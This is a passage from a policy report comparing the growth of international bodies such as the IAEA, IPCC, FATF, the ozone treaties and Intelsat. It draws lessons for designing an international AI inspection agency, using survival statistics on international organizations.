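Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, notes that the agency can inspect and report but must leave punishment to the Security Council and individual countries. Its work is still useful, because governments argue less about the facts when a trusted body has checked them. But any permanent member can veto punishment by the Council, so the problem that preoccupied Baruch remains unsolved.

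### What the founders contributed

The Statute helped the agency in ways beyond its wording on access. It let the agency take on work under later treaties, and it let the board decide most matters by simple majority, with no vetoes. The finding against Iran in June 2025 passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, and could not have passed if the board had needed consensus. The Statute also gave the agency a direct route to the Security Council, which it first used over Iraq in 1991. Roehrlich adds that the agency's dual mission of spreading nuclear technology and policing it helped countries accept the agency as legitimate.

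The IAEA had a strong legal framework from the start, but its Statute did not oblige any state to accept inspectors. That duty came from a second bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The tools for finding secret sites came largely from the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, one of a series of crises that led to stronger inspections. American control over nuclear supplies and the Soviet change of mind were also essential to making the IAEA a strong inspectorate, and the agency's staff could not have arranged either.

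The slow route also had a drawback, because nuclear weapons spread in the meantime. By the time the treaty took effect, France and China had tested bombs and Israel had probably built one. India and Pakistan later built their own, and Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty. A stronger agency in 1957 might have prevented some of this, but India and the Soviet Union opposed even a small safeguards division, so the realistic alternative may have been no agency at all.

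### Is AI similar enough?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI systems are also harder to detect, private companies develop most of them, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

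Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, it helps to know why. Old proposals as radical as Baruch's also make it easier to discuss ambitious ones today. These are good reasons to study the IAEA, but not necessarily to copy it.

Findlay also sees the physical nature of nuclear weapons as an important difference. Someone has to mine uranium, enrich it and build it into a weapon, which gives inspectors something to count. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the advanced chip, because only a few companies can make the best ones. But once developers have trained a model, anyone who obtains a copy can run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than training required.

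Findlay recommends involving companies from the beginning, because the IAEA kept the nuclear industry at a distance and has only recently begun to correct this. Microsoft published this advice and has an obvious interest in it, but an agency would find it hard to inspect data centres unless the companies that run them cooperated.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that additional bombs add little military value once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but there is no obvious point at which extending a lead in AI stops being worthwhile. Countries may therefore be less willing to accept limits on AI. But agreement is easier in other ways, because the great powers today have more in common, and know more about each other, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

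The pace of change in AI may cause the most trouble for inspectors. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for its first bomb, figures that go back to a UN study in the mid-1960s. Critics think they are too high, but they have remained usable for decades. An AI agency might have to revise any computing-power threshold every year. The IAEA's founders anticipated a smaller version of this problem, so the Statute lets the board add to its list of the most important nuclear materials without an amendment.

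## What became of institutions that began small?

The IPCC began with a handful of staff, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began without a treaty, the ozone treaties began with one that set no limits on pollution, and the satellite organization Intelsat began on temporary terms. All four became important. But a body can become famous without gaining any authority, so how much governments came to respect its work should be judged separately from what it became able to do.

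### The climate panel

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 to assess climate change, its likely effects and possible responses. That December, the UN General Assembly asked the heads of both bodies to use the new panel to produce recommendations on subjects ranging from the state of the science to the elements of a possible climate treaty.

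The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had very few resources at first. When its Bureau, a steering group of 15 countries, first met in February 1989, the United States explained how the panel could spend an American contribution of $50,000 (IPCC, 1989). Malta complained that nobody seemed to be working on the legal questions in the panel's mandate. The United States also raised the question of the panel's legal status, which the Bureau left for others to settle.

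The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990. That December the General Assembly gave the job of negotiating a treaty to a separate committee of governments, so the panel lost the most political part of its mandate within about two years of its founding. It has since described its work as relevant to policy but neutral about which policies to choose.

*Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, a network of science academies, found that the number of authors tripled and the length of the reports quadrupled between the IPCC's first assessment and its fourth, published in 2007. Drafts of the fourth drew 90,000 comments. When the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize that year, its secretariat had grown from four people to about ten, and by March 2026 the secretariat had 17.

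The IPCC's income did not grow as much as its reputation. Figures from the IPCC (2025) imply that its trust fund received about 4 million Swiss francs a year on average between 1989 and 2009, and about 6 million a year between 2010 and 2024. Most of the money pays for meetings, including travel for scientists and officials from poorer countries. These sums understate the scale of the IPCC's work, because volunteers write its reports, governments host the technical support offices, and the two parent bodies pay the secretariat's two most senior officials.

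Governments keep close control of what the panel publishes. They agree on each report's outline and nominate its authors. The authors have the final say over the long chapters, but governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend the approval sessions and can reject wording that contradicts the chapters.

This procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it in climate negotiations a year later. The procedure also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures showing countries' emissions grouped by income from one summary, although the material stayed in the underlying chapters.

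The InterAcademy Council reviewed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2010, after the panel's fourth assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that was far too early. The council found that the panel's basic management structure had not changed since the first assessment, and recommended an executive committee with some outside members and an elected executive director. Within two months the panel had adopted new rules on uncertainty, unpublished sources and correcting mistakes, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010). It later set up an executive committee but kept its appointed Secretary. The reforms made the panel's reports more reliable but gave it no new power over governments.

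The IPCC gained influence in one technical area. It publishes methods for estimating a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and the parties to the Kyoto Protocol and then the Paris Agreement made these methods compulsory. As with the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obligation came from a separate agreement. The IPCC still cannot require a government to do anything, so its mandate has barely grown, and has arguably shrunk. Its output and standing, however, have grown a great deal.

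### The panel in 2026

The panel's reputation has also made governments more eager to control it. Under the Paris Agreement, countries will complete a "global stocktake" of climate action in late 2028, and many want the next three IPCC reports to be ready for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing some of them afterwards. Opponents of the faster schedule say it would leave developing countries too little time to contribute research and review drafts.

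In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They could not agree on a budget either. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the timetable by the end of the year.

Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that an online meeting of the IPCC in early December produced a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable for its seventh assessment report (AR7) until March. The panel announced that it could continue its work. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs its group on climate science, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

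The United States has made the IPCC's work harder. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 announced that the country would leave both the IPCC and the UN climate treaty (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit). The panel replied that the United States did not need to withdraw formally, because participation had always been voluntary (E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*). The United States stayed away from the March session in Bangkok (Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back*, 2026).

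It had provided about 30 percent of the trust fund's contributions since 1989. IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) put the fund's income for 2025 at 3.8 million francs and its spending at 6.9 million, which left 14.7 million in the bank. If income stayed the same and spending rose to the approved budget of 10 million francs a year, the money would run out in less than two and a half years.

Other countries could fill the gap in the IPCC's funding, as they have before. The United States gave nothing in 2017, during the first Trump administration, and the following year France pledged 4.7 million Swiss francs over four years. But the IPCC's members owe no dues, so its secretariat can only ask them for money. After 38 years, the IPCC is one of the best-known scientific bodies in the world, yet it nearly ended 2026 without a budget for 2027.

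### Money laundering and the power of a list

The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in 1989 to study how criminals launder money, or disguise where it came from, and to suggest what governments should do. It had 16 members, no treaty and a temporary mandate. In 1990 it published 40 non-binding recommendations, mainly about drug money.

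FATF members then began to evaluate one another. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries examine a country's laws, visit it and rate how well its system works. Members discuss the ratings at a plenary meeting, but they can overrule the assessors only by consensus, not counting the country under review. This makes the findings hard to block, as with panel rulings at the WTO, and the FATF set up the process without a treaty.

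In 2000 and 2001 the FATF went further and publicly named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, none of them members. By 2006 it had removed them all from the list, most after they passed new laws. It now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous, such as North Korea. Members can now be put on the grey list too, as South Africa and Türkiye have been.

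The lists work through banks. Suppose a bank in a small country wants to send dollars abroad for its customers. It usually needs an account at a larger bank in New York or another financial centre, and FATF members regulate almost all such banks. Once the FATF lists the small country, those regulators expect the larger bank to check its business with that country more closely. The extra checks cost money, and the larger bank may decide the account is no longer worth keeping. Importers and investors suffer even though no government has imposed a sanction.

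In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold compared 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some of this very large effect may reflect other troubles that listed countries tend to have, although Kida and Paetzold tried to allow for them. The threat of grey-listing is much weaker against countries that other sanctions have already shut out of the financial system.

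After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF expanded its work to cover terrorist finance. By the end of October its members had met in Washington and issued eight recommendations on the subject. A UN treaty on terrorist finance already existed, but only four countries had ratified it before the attacks, and it did not enter into force until April 2002. The FATF could move faster because its members did not need their parliaments to approve a new mandate, and because it already had evaluators and rules to build on. In 2019, 30 years after the FATF was created as a temporary group, ministers gave it an open-ended mandate.

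The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has remained informal where informality benefits its most powerful members. *Shades of (in)formality* (Rodriguez Toribio, 2022) uses FATF documents and 21 interviews to trace how its rules changed. Powerful members made the rules on its subjects and monitoring much more formal. They kept enforcement, admission, decision-making and the secretariat looser, which let them keep control and avoid some accountability.

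### Who answers for the lists?

The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories are expected to follow its standards. Most take part through nine regional bodies, which can attend its meetings and comment but do not help make its decisions. *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task Force*, a review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, collects complaints about this arrangement. South Africa is the only African member. A country that disagrees with a final decision has no formal way to appeal. David Lewis, a former head of the secretariat, complained that governments constantly pressed him to hire their own officials.

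Poorer countries also have fewer people who can supervise banks and trace money. Some have rushed laws through parliament to avoid a listing and then failed to apply them. Defenders of the current arrangement reply that if every country had an equal vote, governments would weaken the standards. They may be right, but this does not explain why a listed country should have no independent appeal.

Critics can also point to the United States, which never appeared on the grey list even though FATF evaluations in 2006 and 2016 gave it the lowest rating for its rules on revealing who really owns a company. A small country with the same weakness would have been at greater risk of being listed. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

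The FATF has undoubtedly gained power over governments, but it is unclear how much crime the system prevents. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. In a 2022 review, the FATF itself found that countries had become much better at passing the required laws than at getting results from them.

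### The ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a framework convention for protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and share information, but not to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. Negotiators had failed to agree on cuts, so they arranged to continue talks.

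Two months after the signing, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required its parties to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The hole had alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet established its cause. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that chlorine from man-made chemicals was largely responsible, and the parties then moved much faster. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their date forward to 1996.

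They could do this because of a procedure in the protocol. The parties can tighten limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers by an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratifications. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, and the original rule also required that majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Adding new chemicals still takes an amendment. At their 1990 meeting in London the parties used both methods:

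| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tighter limits on listed chemicals | New chemicals or new institutions |
| Countries bound | All parties | Those that ratify |
| Start of the London changes | March 1991 | August 1992 |

The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the vote has mattered mainly as a threat. A reluctant government knows that it may be outvoted if it holds out, and that the only sure way to avoid an adjustment is to leave the treaty. The parties pooled authority, but only over a narrow list of chemicals.

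Courts may not accept every automatic update. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that the parties' later decisions on exemptions for a pesticide were not enforceable law in the United States. The case did not concern adjustments, which the protocol expressly provides for. Still, it suggests that an AI treaty with rules that experts or governments can update should describe the update procedure in its own text.

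### Getting everyone to join

The protocol also gave outsiders reasons to join. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later to stop exporting them to those countries. A country with a growing refrigerator industry therefore risked losing both its supplies and its customers.

This threat was not enough for poorer countries. China and India planned to produce millions of refrigerators and did not want to pay more for them to help solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added a fund to pay the extra costs of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

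The parties also changed the voting rule. A two-thirds majority must now include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others, regardless of their consumption. The fund and the new voting rule were part of a second bargain, struck three years after the original treaty was signed in 1987. Poorer countries joined a stronger treaty and got money and a larger say in return.

Affordable substitutes made all this easier, because companies could keep selling refrigerators. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that alternatives could be ready within several years if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Companies invested in substitutes partly because they expected stricter rules, so it is hard to separate cause from effect.

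One family of substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Small island states proposed limiting them under the protocol in 2009, and the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. It took effect in 2019, and scientists estimate that it could prevent 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, so the parties were extending an ozone treaty to a different problem. They needed an amendment to do this, but could use the existing fund, reporting rules and network of national officials.

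The Montreal Protocol has never had an international inspectorate. Governments report their own production, and scientists can check the total because CFCs collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an AI agency could not count on outside scientists to catch what governments failed to declare.

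The climate negotiators of the early 1990s copied much of this design, with far less success. They agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never joined it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. A treaty can make limits easy to tighten, but the parties still have to want tighter limits. When the negotiations started, almost every industry used fossil fuels and there was no cheap replacement.

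### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat had plenty of money, but it began with few members and provisional rules. The United States wanted a global satellite system quickly, partly to win a victory over the Soviet Union in space. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the American government preferred to negotiate with a small group because this would be faster. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

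These terms strongly favoured the United States. Votes were based on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at the start, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. COMSAT managed the system. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed members with another 12.5 percent of the votes, which required some European support. If members had not agreed on a contract, budget or launch after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so with their support the United States could then proceed without Europe.

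The Europeans accepted because they had no good alternative. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was not advanced enough. In return they got access to the system's inventions and technical data, and a promise of new negotiations within a few years.

The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every inhabited continent. Negotiations on permanent terms began that year and took much longer than the first round. Governments held three conferences before they agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems, which the United States had opposed.

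A promise to renegotiate is usually weak, because the side that likes the existing terms can stall. The United States could have tried this, since the 1964 agreements were to remain in force until permanent ones replaced them. But it wanted as many countries as possible in a single system, and its partners were becoming more able to build their own satellites. The promise also specified who would call the conference and required a report on the options beforehand, which made any delay easier to notice.

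Intelsat thus gained its own management but lost some of its control of the market. Over the next decades, regional systems and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and its members privatized it in 2001. It had also become less useful to the United States after the Cold War. Still, the interim agreements had served their purpose, and the first satellite was in orbit nearly eight years before the permanent terms took effect.

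### Why some grew in power and others in reputation

| Body | What it gained | What it still lacked | Main causes of growth | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Standing, larger reports and compulsory use of its counting methods | Authority over governments and a secure income | Concern about the climate, and treaties that rely on its work | A major role in climate policy within about two years |
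| FATF | Public lists, a second subject and a permanent mandate | A treaty, wide membership and an appeal process | Its members' control of financial centres, and the 2001 attacks | 11 years to the first list, 30 to permanence |
| Montreal Protocol | A full phase-out of CFCs, a fund and limits on HFCs | International inspectors | Adjustments, trade limits, substitutes and the ozone hole | Three years from the protocol to the phase-out and fund |
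| Intelsat | Its own management and a fairer division of votes | Lasting support from its richest members | The promised renegotiation | Nine years |

These cases suggest that outside shocks help most when an institution is ready for them, though famous successes are a skewed sample. The FATF could take on terrorist finance within weeks because it already had members, evaluators and a way to put pressure on outsiders. If it had started work in October 2001, governments would first have had to argue about who should join. The IPCC has published reports through decades of floods and heatwaves, but these disasters have not given it more authority because governments gave the job of negotiating emissions limits to other bodies.

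Leverage over non-members mattered in two cases. FATF members controlled access to major banks, and the ozone treaty's parties controlled most of the trade in CFCs. A group that included the few countries that make advanced chips could start an AI body without the rest of the world and still put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage.

The FATF's treatment of the United States suggests the limits of such a plan. This kind of leverage works better on countries that depend on the members than on the members that provide it. An AI body that controlled chips could probably get a small country to accept inspections of its data centres long before it could get the United States to do so. China could also resist, to the extent that it can make its own chips. But most of the training that inspectors would want to see takes place in those two countries.

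Substitutes are harder to plan for. Some companies may be able to replace a risky general-purpose model with a narrower one that does the same job, and an agency could encourage this by testing the alternatives. But a developer that wants the most capable system in the world will not accept a narrower model as a substitute, whereas most people who bought a refrigerator did not care which refrigerant it used.

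Founders have the most control over what they write into the first agreement. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure and Intelsat's promised renegotiation were easy to accept at the start because neither immediately imposed a stricter rule on anyone. The IPCC's founders arranged nothing similar, and a consensus rule now protects the status quo. An AI body that began with voluntary incident reports could include both devices. Its members could agree to let a qualified majority expand the list of incidents that developers must report, and to hold a conference on inspections by a fixed date. The United States and China might refuse even that, but it would be a smaller request than accepting inspectors on the first day.

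## What do studies of many organizations show?

Political scientists have compiled data on hundreds of international organizations, most of them little known, to see which ones changed, stalled or closed. None of the main studies sorts organizations into those founded with full powers and those that started small, so they offer only indirect evidence on that choice. But they show how often governments rebuild organizations they have founded, and which kinds last.

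### One task or many

*Patterns of international organization* (Lenz, Bezuijen and colleagues, 2014) followed 72 organizations from 1950 to 2010 and divided them into two types. A task-specific organization, such as the World Health Organization, deals with one kind of problem. A general-purpose organization, such as the African Union, can take up almost any concern its members share. Once an organization existed, governments were much less likely to reform it if it was task-specific than if it was general-purpose.

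An AI agency that inspected data centres would be task-specific, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to add to its powers later. But the result depends on what counts as authority, and the scoring somewhat underrates the authority of inspectorates.

To score delegation, the coders first assess how far each organ consists of people who do not represent member governments. For each of six kinds of decision, such as admitting members or making policy, they then score the independent organs' role in setting the agenda, making the final decision and settling disputes. They average these three scores to get a delegation score for each kind of decision, then average the six results to get the organization's score.

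Suppose an AI agency's secretariat scored 1 for setting the agenda on policy, 0 for final decisions and 0.5 for settling disputes. Its policy score would be the average of these, 0.5. If governments kept control of the other five kinds of decision, its overall score would be 0.5 divided by 6, or about 0.08. The score would hardly change if its inspectors could enter any data centre without notice, because entering a building is not one of the six kinds of decision.

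In *Delegation and pooling*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) base the pooling score on the voting rule, how decisions are ratified and how far they bind members.

Both scores are based on formal rules. Heldt and Schmidtke object that an organization's power also depends on whether it has the staff and money to do its work, and they propose tracking staff and money alongside its tasks and the range of issues it covers. A formal measure could also miss much of the growth of the IAEA and the OPCW, which took on important new work without amending their founding treaties to do so. Single-task bodies may therefore grow more than their record of formal reforms suggests, at least within their original task.

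### Why some founding contracts leave room to grow

In *The basic set up*, a chapter of *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) trace the difference between the two types to how much the founders have in common. Governments whose peoples feel some sense of community can sign an open-ended contract and work out later what to do together. Other governments can still cooperate, but on a clearly defined problem. The book uses a sample of 76 organizations. One of its measures of community is whether at least two thirds of the founders share a history, such as having belonged to the same colonial empire and resisted it.

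*Discovering Cooperation* (Lenz and colleagues, 2023) tests an explanation of how 41 regional organizations developed between 1950 and 2019. Under an open-ended contract, members can respond to new problems by adopting new policies. More policies take more work to coordinate, so members hand more authority to independent organs. The data support this explanation, but in organizations made up mostly of democracies, a wider range of policies also brings more public controversy, which holds delegation back.

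This is the best statistical support for gradual growth, but little of it would apply to an AI inspectorate. The United States and China have almost no community of the required kind, and they would probably want a contract that specified exactly what inspectors could do. A broad AI forum could have an open-ended contract, but the regional organizations in the study had decades to discover new tasks.

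Giving an organization a single, specific task has one advantage when its members are very different countries, because democracies and autocracies then have less reason to want different designs. *Democracy, autocracy, and the design of international organizations*, a working paper on 40 organizations from 1950 to 2019, finds that the mix of democracies and autocracies among the members is related to an organization's design only if the organization is general-purpose.

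### How many organizations die?

Many international organizations have ceased to exist, often while still young. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a census by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni of 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, had ended. Of those 218, 47 ended within ten years of their founding and about half within twenty.

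Successors replaced 61 of the organizations, and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body, so some of the work probably continued in nearly half of the cases counted as deaths. Another 48 faded away without anyone formally closing them.

Technical and scientific organizations died less often than most, while security organizations had the highest death rate when replacement by a successor is counted as survival. An AI agency would be hard to classify, since testing models is technical work but the results could affect military power. Organizations with many members also lasted longer, but size may be a result of success as well as a cause, since successful organizations attract members.

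The census also examines the First World War, which 31 of the 47 existing organizations survived. One survivor, the European commission that managed the lower Danube, had unusual powers for such a narrow job. It collected dues from ships, borrowed money and issued binding rules without its members' direct approval. A secretariat for standardising the names of drugs, founded in 1902, had only nine members when the war began and soon stopped working. The Danube commission's powers probably helped it survive, but governments also had far more to lose from a closed river than from inconsistent drug names.

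### Staff and survival

Debre and Dijkstra drew a sample of 150 organizations from a list of 534, adding a few prominent ones such as the UN and the EU. By 2014, 89 were still alive, 36 had died, 16 had been succeeded by a new organization and nine had joined an existing one. They then estimated how various features changed the risk of each ending in a given year. Their coefficients for 1945 to 2014 imply the following:

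| Feature | Risk of death | Risk of replacement by a new organization |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff | About 89% lower | No clear effect |
| More developed institutions, such as ways to settle disputes | No clear effect | About 81% lower |
| Flexible founding treaty | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Members that vote differently at the UN | No clear effect | Higher |

The estimate for staff is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 41 to 98 percent. It may also be too high. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the others had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organization as small if they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, so some failed organizations may count as small only because they left poor records.

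Still, staff plausibly help an organization survive. When the United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, the agency's officials led the response to the budget crisis. Only four large organizations in the sample died, and three of them, including the League of Nations, died because of enormous shocks such as the Second World War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, worked on computing. It closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with it, and an AI agency might face similar problems.

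*What Kills International Organizations?*, a later article by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, finds that external shocks are a leading reason international organizations end. Debre and Dijkstra find no clear effect of war between members or of falling national income, and think that major shocks mostly end organizations without much staff. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that some withdrawals hasten an organization's end, but that when a region's dominant power leaves, the remaining members may reform the organization or become more committed to it.

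Debre and Dijkstra also checked whether organizations changed size. Most that started small stayed small. Six moved from the small class to the large one, and only two of those, the GATT and a Caribbean development bank, grew far beyond 50 staff. At least half the sample was probably small, so fewer than one small organization in ten moved up. That rate is low, but many of the others had modest tasks and no reason to grow. Some of the organizations classed as large had also started small but expanded quickly.

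Fifty people is a small staff, about a tenth of what the OPCW had in its first full year. The result is a reason to avoid a tiny secretariat, but it does not show that an agency needs hundreds of inspectors when it opens.

Amendment rules may still matter despite the result for flexible treaties. Debre and Dijkstra recorded only whether a treaty had an amendment or expiry clause, so a treaty whose amendments any member could veto scored the same as one that two thirds of members could amend. They also measured survival, and an organization can survive for decades without gaining any powers.

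Of the 60 organizations in their study that allowed majority voting, 12 died, after about 15 years on average. Organizations with majority voting were at greater risk than consensus bodies in their early years, but at lower risk after roughly a decade. Perhaps some governments leave when they first start losing votes, and those that remain find it easier to act.

### Alive, dead or neither

An organization can hold meetings and pay its staff while achieving almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organizations that aimed to create free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. For each year, Gray used the members' wealth, distance, languages and colonial history to estimate how much they should trade. An organization counted as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. If it was active but its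 members traded less than predicted, it was a zombie. If it was inactive, it was dead.

About 52 percent of the organizations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. A count of those that still existed would therefore have included many that were making little progress.

The measure is crude, since members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organization. It can also miss useful changes of direction. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade after its founding in 1975, but it moved into security in 1990 and became widely respected for peacekeeping.

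Gray found that organizations did better when their officials could act independently and when their headquarters were in places where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives its staff for living there. The Caribbean Community, for example, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. As the city became poorer and more violent, the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts.

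Member governments that expect little from an organization might give its staff little freedom, and the staff's level of independence would then be a result of the governments' attitude. Gray tried to deal with this by measuring how much independence officials had in practice instead of how much the treaty gave them. But this could make the problem worse, because members may give officials more freedom once an organization is doing well.

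Ambitious founding plans did not help these organizations survive. In one of Gray's three main models, each step up in the planned depth of integration, such as from a free-trade area to a customs union, almost doubled the odds that an organization was dead rather than alive. The other two models showed no clear effect. At most, this is a reason not to promise more than members will carry out.

### Does enforcement make treaties work?

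Hoffman and colleagues (2022) combined 224 studies to see whether treaties achieve their intended effects. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises their finding that treaties have often fallen short, except in trade and finance. Those that worked did so largely by changing what governments regarded as normal, and not only through slow legal processes. Enforcement was the main feature negotiators could change to make a treaty more effective.

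This is probably the strongest statistical argument for giving an AI agency real powers early. But part of the difference could arise because governments are more willing to include enforcement in treaties on easy problems. Suppose 80 percent of treaties on easy problems succeed and 20 percent of those on hard problems do, with or without enforcement. If three quarters of the treaties with enforcement deal with easy problems, and only one quarter of those without it do, the success rates will be 65 and 35 percent, a gap of 30 percentage points even though enforcement has no effect.

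The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Governments may insist on enforcement when cheating is especially tempting. Treaties with strong enforcement would then face harder problems and look less effective than they are.

Enforcement also covers very different measures. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples. An agency with a small staff and no power to fine anyone could name countries that refused inspections, and the FATF's lists show that being named can hurt. Fining a large AI company would require much firmer legal powers. Founders cannot learn which of these measures an AI agency needs from an average across all kinds of enforcement.

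### The organizations nobody counted

An organization has to exist before anyone can study how long it lasts. The trade body planned in the Havana Charter never opened, so it does not lower the survival rate of ambitious institutions. Many very small bodies probably disappeared before any yearbook listed them, so they do not lower the survival rate of modest ones. Invented numbers show how much this could matter:

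| | Ambitious founding bargain | Small start |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Opened | 30 | 80 |
| Lasted long enough for researchers to count | 30 | 50 |
| Alive after 30 years | 27 | 40 |
| Survival rate among those counted | 90% | 80% |
| Survival rate among all attempts | 27% | 40% |

A researcher who had data only on the counted organizations would conclude that ambitious founding bargains did better. A government deciding what to attempt would care more about the last row, where small starts do better. Nobody knows the real numbers for the first two rows, and even with them the government couldn't tell from a body's survival whether it had become useful.

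The usual lists of international organizations also leave out some of the best examples of gradual growth. Roger and Rowan (2020) point out that standard datasets count only organizations founded by legally binding agreements, which excludes the FATF. Many lists also omit bodies created by other such organizations, such as the IPCC. Both omissions could make small beginnings look less promising than they are.

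Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, estimates that informal organizations make up as much as a third of all active intergovernmental organizations, which is too many to ignore. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why their members sometimes increase delegation. This is the question that matters for an AI network without a treaty, and data on treaty organizations cannot answer it.

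Debre and Dijkstra class the GATT as a failure because the WTO replaced it, but they recognise that replacement can be a way for cooperation to expand. For supporters of stronger trade rules, the change from the GATT to the WTO was growth. Organizations with less developed institutions were more likely to be replaced, so an AI body that began as a loose forum might grow mainly by being replaced by another organization. Its members would then have to negotiate a new founding agreement.

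### What founders of an AI agency could take from this

Founders of a single-task agency should assume that they may get few chances to rewrite its treaty. If they already agree on a power the agency will need, such as naming countries that block inspections, they have good reason to include it at the start. If they do not agree, they cannot use the statistics to decide whether to hold out for a stronger treaty or accept a weaker one, because the data include so few of the negotiations that collapsed.

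They have more control over staffing. A secretariat of 60 to 100 people in a city where AI specialists want to live would cost little compared with a worldwide inspectorate. It might also make the agency harder to close. That is useful only if the agency is worth keeping, and its staff could defend their jobs just as effectively after the agency's tests had become obsolete.

In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes judging an organization's health by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past record. This would reveal an AI agency that had stopped working, but not one that carried out the same 200 inspections every year while the number of large data centres tripled. If those inspections covered 60 percent of the centres at first, they would end up covering 20 percent. Founders could detect this kind of decline by also tracking the share of centres inspected.

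## How have international AI bodies developed so far?

Governments began creating international bodies for AI only in 2020, and most of those bodies are less than three years old. The IAEA had not carried out any inspections at that age, so it is too early to tell what the AI bodies will become. But their record already shows whether each body's mandate has grown, shrunk or stayed the same, and whether the bodies with a treaty have more power than those without one.

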